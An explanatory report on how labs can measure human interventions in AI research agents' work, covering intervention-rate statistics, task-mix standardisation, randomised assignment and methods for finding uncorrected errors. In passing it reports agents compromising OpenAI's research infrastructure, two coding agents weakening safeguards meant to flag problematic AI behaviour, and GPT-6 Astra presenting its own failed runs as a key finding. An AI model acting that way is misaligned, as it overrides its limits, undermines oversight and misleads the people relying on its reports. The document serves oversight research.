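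OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable because guessing would add errors, but the omitted tasks are unlikely to be typical, since it is harder to tell whether an analysis was sound than whether a program runs. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are unaided successes, 30 are not, and 30 are uncertain. Excluding the uncertain ones gives a rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Readers can calculate this range if a company publishes the share of uncertain outcomes.

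The chart of success over time also omitted points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The user minimum is stricter, because each user contributes at least one session. It prevents a few heavy users from determining a point, although one user could still account for most of the sessions. It also removes rare kinds of work, which may include the most ambitious.

### OpenAI's November figures

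On November 18, OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which reported unaided success directly.

| Task group | Period | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four human hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four human hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight human hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight human hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
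| Writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users) | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

These figures are estimates, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI revised its method to compare March with October. The figures for those two months are therefore comparable with each other but not with the September chart. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

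The increases are too large to be explained by small samples. Even if each monthly figure came from only 50 independent tasks, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 5 to 41 percentage points for two-to-four-hour tasks and about 6 to 38 for the longer tasks. A more serious concern is that the tasks may have differed between months. The conditions also changed. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and restored it with significant new restrictions. If these removed access that agents previously had, people would have had to help more often, and the figures would understate the improvement.

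The longer tasks went better than a constant hourly risk would predict. At a constant risk, an agent that gets through three hours of work unaided 46% of the time should get through six hours 21% of the time (0.46 × 0.46), but OpenAI reports 35% for the longer group. The same calculation for March gives 5%, against a reported 13%. People may hand over a long job only when it suits an agent. Much of the risk may come at the start, when an agent may misunderstand the request. The estimates of how long the tasks would take a human may also exaggerate the difference between the groups. Any of these would make it unsafe to convert OpenAI's percentages into interventions per hour.

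Some coverage counted a task as failed whenever agents didn't complete it unaided. TechRadar summarised Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) by claiming that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". That 75% also includes tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in, perhaps with a single sentence. OpenAI's September finding suggests that there are many such tasks, at least among long ones.

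The November post also included a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. This is strong evidence that researchers find the agents valuable, but the agents could still need constant direction. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A success rate on delegated tasks would leave out most of this, because it covers only the work done after someone has decided what is worth delegating.

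### How precise a rate is

A laboratory should calculate the rate by dividing total interventions by total hours. Averaging the rates of individual sessions gives short sessions too much weight. If one session has an intervention in 6 minutes of work and another has one in 9.9 hours, the overall rate is 0.2 per hour, but the average of the two rates is about 5 per hour.

Suppose people intervene 12 times in 400 human-equivalent hours. The rate is 12 / 400 = 0.03 interventions per hour, but the same agent doing similar work could easily have had 8 interventions or 17. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The exact 95% confidence interval for the expected count is then 6.2 to 21.0, or 0.016 to 0.052 interventions per hour, so the upper end is more than three times the lower end.

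A common shortcut calculates the interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 times the square root of the count. For 12 interventions, it gives a rate of 0.013 to 0.047, which is too low at both ends. For one intervention, the lower limit is negative. For none, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be zero.

The zero case has a simple correct answer. The probability of seeing no interventions in *T* hours at a true rate *R* is *e*^(−*RT*). This falls to 5% when *RT* is about 3, so the upper 95% limit is

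*R* ≤ 3 / *T*

If an agent runs for 100 hours with no interventions, its true rate could still be as high as 0.03 per hour, or about 0.037 with a two-sided interval. A hundred hours without an intervention is therefore not enough to distinguish an agent that never needs help from the one that needed it 12 times in 400 hours.

A change in the rate is harder to establish than the rate itself. If the number of interventions falls from 12 in 400 hours to 6 in the next 400, the rate has halved, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 81% to a rise of 33%. With ten times as much work and the same two rates, the interval would run from a 63% fall to a 32% fall. A team of a few people can hardly ever demonstrate monthly progress this way, while a company with thousands of sessions can easily rule out chance as the explanation for such a change.

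### Interventions that come in clusters

The Poisson interval is too narrow if interventions come in clusters, as they probably do. Some researchers check more closely than others, and some projects have badly documented code. One faulty instruction file can cause the same mistake in thirty sessions.

Suppose the 400 hours came from 20 researchers who each delegated 20 hours of work. One of them intervened seven times, five intervened once, and the other fourteen never did. The mean is 0.6 interventions per researcher. If the interventions were independent, the variance should also be about 0.6, but it is 2.46, roughly four times as large. As a rough correction, the laboratory can divide both the interventions and the hours by four and treat the data as 3 interventions in 100 hours. The rate is still 0.03, but the interval widens from 0.016–0.052 to about 0.006–0.088.

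A more flexible method is to resample whole researchers. A computer draws 20 researchers at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval is also rough, because there are only 20 researchers and one is an extreme case. No formula can determine whether the person with seven interventions is unusually careful or has an unusually difficult project, so someone should read that person's logs.

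Collecting more sessions from the same people doesn't solve the problem. Ten thousand sessions from 20 researchers are good evidence about those 20, but weaker evidence about the next 20 the laboratory hires, so a company should publish the number of people behind a rate as well as the number of hours.

### Showing that a failure is rare

Self-driving cars made the cost of proving rarity plain. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were as safe as people. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the probability of a failure in any one mile and *R* = 1 − *F* is the car's reliability, the chance of driving *n* miles without failure is *R*ⁿ. To be confident at level *C* that the car is at least this reliable, a tester needs

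*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, *n* is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the failure rate *F* is small, the formula reduces to 3 / *F*, the same rule as for an agent with no interventions.

Real cars would have some fatal crashes, which increases the number of test miles required. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ with 95% confidence, a tester needs about (1.96 / δ)² events. A precision of 20% therefore requires 96 deaths, which at the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety, and that the cars' performance would become harder to measure as it improved.

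*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations of this kind, by RAND and the companies Mobileye and Volvo, rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method from epidemiology for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for the 8.8 billion miles, because the normal distribution is a good approximation for 96 events, and Kalra and Paddock recommend exact intervals for fewer than about 30. It matters more for Mobileye's target of a 99.9% improvement over human drivers, because at that death rate the 30 billion miles in Mobileye's calculation would produce less than one expected death.

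Ordinary interventions are far more common than fatal crashes, so a laboratory can measure their rate with much less work. Reaching 20% precision requires 96 interventions, which would take 192 human-equivalent hours to collect at 0.5 interventions per hour, 3,200 hours at 0.03 per hour, and 96,000 hours at one per thousand hours. As the agents improve and interventions become rarer, the estimate becomes less precise unless people delegate correspondingly more work.

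The most serious interventions are closer to the case of the cars. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A laboratory that saw no such event in 10,000 hours could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above three per 10,000 hours. If it then delegated a million hours of work a year, its record would still be consistent with as many as 300 such events a year.

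## Comparing periods and laboratories when the tasks differ

A laboratory's intervention figures can shift when its researchers delegate different tasks, as Waymo's did when it moved into San Francisco. Confidence intervals account only for chance, so they don't cover this kind of shift. California's mileage reports didn't record what the driving involved, but a laboratory can record what each task involved and use that to make fairer comparisons.

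### The operating domain of a research agent

A research agent's operating domain is the kinds of task people give it and the conditions in which it works, just as a car's is the roads it uses, the weather it drives in and the speeds it travels at. At least seven features of the domain can change the intervention rate even if the agent stays the same.

| Feature | What to record | How it can change the rate |
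|---|---|---|
| Phase of research | Whether the agent is planning, coding, running experiments or analysing | Agents need more help in some phases than in others |
| Difficulty | Human-equivalent hours and the expertise required | Harder tasks offer more chances to go wrong |
| Clarity of the goal | Whether the request describes a finished result | Vague requests lead to questions and misunderstandings |
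| Ease of checking | Whether a test can show that the work is right | With a good test, the agent can find its own mistakes |
| Codebase | Its size, documentation and tests | Unwritten conventions lead to corrections |
| Permissions | Which tools, data and computers the agent may use | Tighter limits lead to more requests for access |
| User experience | How well the person knows the project and the agent | Experienced users give fuller instructions but may interrupt more |

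Recording the type of task is not enough to hold difficulty constant. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT. The academics followed up on about a third of requests, for instance by asking for a check or a revision. Within the same scientific task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. Much of this work was reading and writing, so the one-third figure may not apply to coding agents, but the effect of difficulty probably does.

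People are more likely to see faults that are easy to check for. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that people could not easily use as it was, because of gaps in its tests, poor formatting or low general quality. Those agents are now old, but a team that relied on automated tests could still miss such faults.

A change in permissions can also change what people work on. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. A comparison of agents before and after the restriction would therefore cover different projects as well as different permissions.

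### Epoch AI's taxonomy

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI proposes a way to classify the work itself. The approach is borrowed from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's descriptions of computer research are too broad for this purpose, so Epoch listed over sixty tasks in six categories. The last column below applies them to the duplicate-filter project from the earlier sections.

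| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Choosing to test the filter on a larger model |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a comparison with three random seeds |
| Build | Code and datasets | Fixing the data-loading bug |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware and serving | Watching the training job for crashes |
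| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Averaging the scores and judging the difference |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Posting the results on the team's page |

Epoch split a task further if AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This also makes intervention rates more useful, because an average is more informative when the tasks it covers need similar amounts of help. Epoch chose not to sort tasks by stage of model development, such as pre-training and post-training, partly because work like writing experiment code would appear under several stages.

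Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, but success rates can differ widely within engineering. OpenAI's unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, and a single rate for "engineering" would hide that gap. A laboratory also needs a written rule for tasks that fit more than one category. Inference code, for example, could fit under "build", because it is code, or under "run", which includes serving models to users.

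Epoch also rated how far AI had automated each task, from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises and corrects it. At level 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch describes the ratings as quite subjective. A laboratory could use its intervention rate for each task to help distinguish levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "led" closely resembles level 4, so its 26% figure is compatible with frequent human corrections.

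The duplicate-filter session passes through several of the taxonomy's categories, so the laboratory should assign each intervention to the category of work it corrected and divide the estimated hours the same way. It should also judge difficulty and clarity from the opening request and the state of the project at that time. A classifier that reads the whole session may label a task "hard" because the researcher kept correcting the agent. A worse agent would then seem to have received harder tasks, and adjusting for difficulty would hide its decline in performance.

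Epoch expects to add tasks to its list and sharpen the descriptions, and notes that future AI systems may do research in ways the current list does not cover. A laboratory should therefore use one version of the list throughout its published series, and test any new version on old logs before adopting it, as it would with a new classifier.

### How the task mix can imitate or hide progress

Suppose an agent completes 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another without human help. With equal numbers of each, it succeeds on 52% of tasks overall. If researchers change the mix to 80% of the easier kind and 20% of the harder, the overall success rate rises to 68%, although the agent has not improved at either.

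OpenAI's published figures are consistent with an effect like this. OpenAI used Epoch's taxonomy to classify its coding agents' tokens and found that use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, but technical help and monitoring runs then increased notably. OpenAI reported a 23-point improvement for two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. With the two success rates above, the share of easier tasks would have to grow by about 43 percentage points to raise the overall success rate that much. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement. Readers cannot work out how much from token counts, which do not measure how many tasks of each kind researchers delegated.

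A harder mix of tasks can also hide real progress. In the next example, the agent needs less help with both easy and hard tasks, but people give it many more hard ones.

| | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour, easy work | 0.2 | 0.1 | −50% |
| Interventions per hour, hard work | 2.0 | 1.5 | −25% |
| Mix of hours, easy/hard | 80/20 | 40/60 | |
| **Overall rate** | **0.56** | **0.94** | **+68%** |
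| **Rate standardised to the first mix** | **0.56** | **0.38** | **−32%** |

The overall rate correctly shows that people now have to step in more often per hour of work. But it is a poor measure of the agent, which would have needed about a third less help if the work had stayed the same.

### Reporting by category and standardising

The simplest remedy is to publish a rate for each category, along with the hours and the number of people behind it. This takes little work once the logs are labeled, but the categories soon become too small. Epoch's six categories and four groups of task length make 24 combinations. Adding two levels each of clarity and ease of checking, and three of permissions, makes 288, so 10,000 sessions would average only 35 per combination, fewer than OpenAI required for a point on its chart. Some of the small categories will also improve by chance, and a company could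 choose one of those for its headline.

To combine the categories into one number, a laboratory can standardise them, as demographers do when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations:

1. Label the tasks in both periods by the same rules.
2. Choose a fixed mix, measured in shares of human-equivalent hours.
3. Calculate the intervention rate for each category in each period.
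4. Multiply each rate by the category's fixed share, and add the results.

In symbols, if *wₖ* is the fixed share of category *k* and *Rₖ* is its rate, then

standardised rate = Σ *wₖRₖ*

For the second period in the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.38. Using the second period's mix for both periods instead gives 1.28 and 0.94, a fall of 27%. Both calculations show a fall because the agent improved in both categories, but the size of the fall differs.

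The choice of task mix can decide which of two laboratories looks better. Suppose laboratory A has 0.1 interventions per hour on easy work and 2.0 on hard work, and laboratory B has 0.3 and 1.2. A has the lower standardised rate if hard work makes up less than 20% of the mix, and B does if it makes up more. Neither ranking is more correct. A fair comparison would give the rates for each category or show the standardised rate under several mixes, and the laboratories should agree on the mixes before they see the results.

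If task weights change from year to year, differences in the mix of tasks can distort the comparison again. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the share of research performed by AI, weighted by human working time, as one of three measures that should be public. If an index like this used the time people currently spend on each task, a task that agents had almost taken over would count for very little, and the index would understate their progress. Fixed weights avoid this, but they reflect the laboratory's work less accurately over time.

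Standardising also works badly for categories with little recent data. Suppose a category has a fixed share of 20%, but agents have done only 10 hours of it this year, with three interventions. It adds 0.06 interventions per hour to the standardised rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.18. If agents did none of that work in one of the periods, the laboratory has no rate to use for that period. It can either compare only the categories that both periods share or link neighbouring periods, as statisticians do for inflation when new products appear. For example, a 20% fall followed by a 10% fall gives a linked fall of 28%. Errors in each link carry over into the later ones.

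Companies may not want to publish their task mix, because it could reveal what they are working on. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers. A shared public mix would partly solve this problem, since a company could publish a rate standardised to that mix without disclosing its own. The companies would still have to count interventions, estimate hours and label tasks in the same way.

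### Repeating a fixed panel of tasks

Statistical adjustment can only account for differences between tasks that were recorded. If this year's debugging tasks are subtler than last year's but have the same labels, this year's standardised intervention rate will still be too high. A laboratory can avoid this by giving successive agents the same tasks.

A laboratory might choose 40 finished tasks from its logs, spread across Epoch's categories, and save the files, instructions and permissions as they were when the work began. Each task would be run once with the old agent and once with the new one. People who had not seen the tasks would supervise the runs, with the agent assigned at random, and reviewers would judge the results without knowing which agent had produced them. At three hours of supervision per run, each round would take 240 hours of skilled labour, not counting the reviewing.

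Running the old agent again matters because the supervisors may change between rounds. Chan and colleagues warn that human performance is less reproducible than AI performance, and that the gap between the two depends on the expertise of the people involved. If the laboratory compared new results with last year's records, it could mistake more patient supervisors for a better agent. It therefore has to keep the old model and the software that model used available.

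A panel of tasks becomes less useful as agents improve. Once an agent finishes 38 of 40 tasks without help, the panel can hardly show further progress. This has already happened to many tests. Chan and colleagues mention, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations by early 2026. Tasks that agents still find hard can also become irrelevant if the laboratory changes its methods.

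Even private panel tasks can leak into training data if a laboratory trains models on its own code or old sessions, which may contain the solutions. An agent that has seen the solutions will need little help. The laboratory should keep the panel out of its training data and replace perhaps ten tasks each round, running both agents on the old and new tasks to link the results. If the new agent's advantage is much larger on the old tasks than on the new ones, leakage is one possible reason.

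### Assigning tasks to agents at random

A panel keeps the tasks constant but contains only work that somebody once chose to delegate. Suppose researchers delegate the 60% of their tasks that they think suit the agent, and it finishes half of these unaided. It would finish only 15% of the other tasks unaided. The published success rate is 50%, but the rate for all tasks would be 36%. If researchers then delegated only the most suitable half of the tasks they now give the agent, the published rate might rise to 70% with no change in the agent's ability.

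Random assignment would still give about 36%. Researchers would list their upcoming tasks, and a computer would send a random sample to agents, whether or not the researchers would have delegated those tasks themselves. The laboratory would have to count every task in the sample, including those that people took back. Otherwise, researchers could bias the sample by keeping the hard tasks for themselves.

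Such experiments can be difficult, as METR found when it randomly decided whether software developers could use AI on each task. In an update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in its earlier study, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR warned that the real speed-up could be much higher among the developers and tasks that had dropped out of the experiment.

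Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's reasons for doubting the results. More developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and its time records were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* examines how much the missing tasks and developers could change the estimated speed-up. With assumptions that deliberately favour a high speed-up, it estimates about 20%, compared with 6% overall from METR's data. The higher figure shows how much the result of a randomised experiment can depend on which developers and tasks are included, but it is not a best guess.

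A laboratory could reduce refusals by assigning tasks at random to an old agent or a new one, so that nobody has to work without AI. This would compare the two agents fairly on the tasks people delegate, but it would not show how the agents perform on the tasks people keep for themselves. To learn that, the laboratory would have to give agents some of those tasks too, and accept that they will waste some time and computing power. It should exclude tasks where a mistake could be dangerous or very expensive, so the result will never cover all of its research.

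A laboratory needs about 385 tasks for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unaided success from 40% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If each task takes three human-equivalent hours, that is over 1,100 human-equivalent hours of work per agent. A large company could do this within its ordinary research, but a small team could detect only large changes.

### Publishing what was never delegated

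Two laboratories might each report 0.2 interventions per hour even though one delegates 30% of its research and the other 70%. The intervention rate doesn't reflect this difference, so each laboratory should also publish the share of its total human-equivalent hours that it delegates, preferably for each of Epoch's categories.

The laboratory should also explain the gaps. People may have kept a task because an agent failed at it before, because delegating it is against the rules, because they enjoy it, or because nobody thought to try an agent. The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose would help identify actions that agents may not take without approval, but someone would have to collect the lists from each team and keep them up to date.

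The other reasons are harder to record, because work that people do themselves leaves no agent log. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers spend their time, but acknowledge that it raises privacy concerns. An easier method is to ask a random sample of researchers to list one day's tasks and explain why they did some themselves instead of giving them to an agent. Their estimates of hours would be rough, but it would be easy to spot a category of work that almost everyone still does themselves.

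Records kept for other purposes can help check these answers. OpenAI reported fewer posts in one of its main internal technical support channels during 2026. Several teams noticed falling attendance at the office hours where they helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that agents had taken over some of the help colleagues used to give. An intervention count would miss this change because that help had never been part of an agent's session.

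## Finding the errors that nobody corrected

An intervention log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. If an agent makes a mistake and nobody steps in, the log looks the same as if the agent had done the work correctly. The first section's formula, written with counts instead of hourly rates, shows what the log mixes together:

observed interventions = errors needing correction × share noticed and acted on + unnecessary interventions

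An unnecessary intervention is one made when there was no error to correct, such as stopping a run that was going well. Suppose a team gives the same agent the same work in spring and autumn, but checks it less in autumn.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Errors needing correction | 10 | 10 |
| Share noticed and acted on | 80% | 40% |
| Errors corrected | 8 | 4 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 4 | 1 |
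| **Observed interventions** | **12** | **5** |
| Errors missed | 2 | 6 |

The count falls by 58% although the agent makes as many errors as before, and three times as many of them end up in the team's results. The team would probably also record more unaided successes, because some of the missed errors would be in tasks where nobody intervened.

The team can't separate these quantities using the log alone, but it could work them all out if it also knew how many errors remained in the finished work and how many interventions were unnecessary. In autumn, one of the five interventions was unnecessary, so people corrected four errors. They missed another six, so they caught 40% of the ten errors.

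### Why people may check less as agents improve

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them. As an agent improves, however, people who check its work find mistakes less often. A researcher who finds a mistake in every third result has a good reason to read them all, but if she finds one in every hundred, most of her reading will feel like a waste of time.

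Research on older kinds of automation found that reliable systems can make people complacent, so they monitor less and are less able to step in when something fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found signs of the same complacency in interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. People sometimes made a sensible choice to check less because little was at stake, but some realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. Twelve people's recollections can't show how common this is. Trust doesn't always reduce interventions, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do.

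Most of OpenAI's researchers already run several agents at once, which leaves less time to check each agent's work. Someone with two hours a day for checking can spend all of it on one agent, or 15 minutes on each of eight.

Longer and more complicated output is also harder to check. In an experiment reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to a piece of code, and they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If researchers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as they give agents bigger jobs, even if they try as hard as before.

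### Errors that pass the tests

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Each participant saw correct code, code with a defect that made the automated checks fail, and code with a "silent" defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were often highly confident when they missed them.

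Some of these participants ran generic checks that did not expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A log of such a session could contain plenty of human activity but no useful oversight. Similarly, one user said in an interview that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted mostly of telling the agent that something hadn't worked and to fix it. The tasks in the experiment were short and artificial, so people may do better on projects they know and care about.

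This matters for trends because agents that test their own work will tend to remove the visible failures first. Suppose an agent makes ten errors, of which six are visible because they make a test fail and four are silent. People catch all the visible errors and half the silent ones, or eight in total. A newer agent fixes five of the visible errors before anyone sees them. People now correct three errors instead of eight, a fall of 63%, but they still miss two. The agent has improved and the team has less work, but the results are no more reliable. The share of errors that people catch has also dropped from 80% to 60%, although they are as attentive as before.

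Research probably has a high proportion of silent errors. General code-quality tools look for faulty logic, security holes and poor style, but *scicode-lint* (2026) points out that they don't catch methodology bugs specific to scientific code. For example, if an agent accidentally trains a model on some of its test questions, the program runs without crashing and the score goes up, so a supervisor would have to be suspicious of the higher score to find the mistake.

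### Do people distrust AI's work enough to compensate?

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners who review software changes. About 61% said they required more evidence for changes written by AI than for changes written by people. 44% said they would block a change they were still unsure about if AI had written it, compared with 19% if a person had.

These answers describe intentions, and behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies of public code projects in which many changes by agents received no human review. In the experiment with 385 developers, telling them that AI had written a revision had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it.

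Distrust can also produce unnecessary interventions without catching more errors. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one fix and AI the other, although AI had written both, and let them change their minds. Most participants ignored the labels, but some appeared to switch to the "human" fix because of them, and a few admitted it. Such a switch would count as a rejection of the agent's work, although nobody had found anything wrong with it.

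Participants in the same experiment also preferred fixes with clear explanations of how they worked. That preference is reasonable, but it means an agent could attract fewer objections by writing better explanations, even if its code did not improve.

### What unaided work looks like when people check it

METR's August 2025 study of 18 open-source tasks compared automated tests with human judgement on the same work. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks alone and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

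METR then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four came with inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that passed, though this estimate is rough because the reviewers had not written the original code. A laboratory that relied on the maintainers' tests would have recorded all four as unaided successes.

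The result is now mainly of historical interest, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and current agents do far better on well-defined coding tasks. The method has lasted, which is to check whether the people responsible for a project would accept the work.

Epoch AI applied a similar test to its own work in autumn 2026. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. In November, Hong (2026) reported results with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable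 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Work that scores 82% may still not be ready to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the October outputs if an employee had submitted it. Someone still has to find the requirements that the agent missed, which may take much of the time that delegating the task was supposed to save.

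One of the October failures shows what a missed error can look like in research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The agent then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had finished the task, and a busy reader could easily have believed the finding.

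Epoch's tests are small and reflect one organisation's standards. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, which makes it more likely that no model will pass any of the remaining tasks. Even so, the results give strong reason to doubt that a research task was done well just because nobody intervened. The November models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a laboratory should be wary of letting an agent grade itself.

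### Reviewing a random sample again

The most direct way to count missed errors is to have someone review finished work a second time. A laboratory can't do this for everything, so it should review a random sample that includes sessions in which nobody intervened. The reviewers should not know whether anyone had intervened or which agent did the work. Hiding whether the work was done by a person or an AI system would also help, given how some of Iannone and colleagues' participants reacted to that label. This is difficult if agents have a recognisable style.

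Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 sessions without interventions, and reviewers find a serious error in 15 of a random sample of 100. This suggests that about 150 of the 1,000 sessions contain a serious error, with a 95% interval of roughly 90 to 240. If the laboratory had counted all 1,000 as unaided successes, it should lower the figure to about 850. At two hours per session, reviewing the sample would take 200 hours of skilled work.

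Reviewing only the sessions that look risky finds more errors per hour, and a laboratory should do it for the sake of its research, but it does not show how many errors the other sessions contain. A simple compromise is to review a larger share of the risky sessions than of the others and weight the results. If reviewers check half of the risky sessions and a twentieth of the others, each error they find counts as two in the first group and twenty in the second.

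Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. A plausible explanation is that the second system's errors were easier to locate. Two research agents could likewise make the same number of errors but leave very different numbers of them in their results.

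### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Reviewers miss errors too, so a second review gives only a minimum count of errors. If two reviewers work independently, a laboratory can estimate how many errors both missed by using capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Ecologists catch and mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

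Suppose people corrected 60 real errors during 200 sessions, and two reviewers then check the finished work. Reviewer A finds 30 remaining errors and reviewer B finds 24. They have 18 in common. A therefore found 18 of B's 24 errors, or 75%. If A found 75% of all the errors, there must be 30 / 0.75 = 40. As a formula,

estimated errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

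Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four of the estimated 40 remain unfound. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 36 and 45. People corrected another 60 errors at the time, which makes about 100 in all, so the original supervisors caught about 60%.

This estimate assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, which is usually false because some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. If the work also contained 40 subtle errors that neither reviewer could spot, the reviewers would still have found 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, and the formula would still have given 40. The true number would be 80, and the supervisors would have caught only 43% of all errors. It is therefore safest to treat the capture-recapture result as a low estimate of what people missed.

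This problem would be worse if the reviewers used the same AI assistant, because it could direct them to the same places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed what expert developers paid attention to. The experts found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. Two reviewers with the same AI-written notes might agree closely about the minor problems and give a reassuring estimate while both missed the serious ones.

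### Planting errors

A laboratory can test its reviewers by planting errors in the work. In the example above, suppose it plants 20 errors in copies of the finished work before review, and the two reviewers together find nine of them, or 45%. If they also found 45% of the real errors, the 36 real errors they found imply a total of 36 / 0.45 = 80, twice the capture-recapture estimate. With only 20 planted errors, the total could be anywhere from about 53 to 156, but even 53 is above the capture-recapture range.

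The planted errors have to be about as hard to find as the real ones. A missing file is too easy, and a mistake that nobody could detect from the available records is too hard. The best source is probably the laboratory's own past errors, which are realistic because they actually happened. If an error went unnoticed for two months last year, the laboratory could plant the same error in a new project, but anyone who remembers the original should not be a reviewer.

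The laboratory could measure supervisors' attention directly by planting errors during live sessions. For example, it might change the batch size in an agent's configuration and see whether the researcher notices before the run ends. It would need to reveal every planted error before anyone used the result, and exclude corrections of these errors from the intervention count. It should also tell staff that it plants errors, but not when. Staff may then check more carefully, so the share they catch would apply only while the programme continues. This is a good reason to keep planting a small number of errors permanently instead of running an occasional test.

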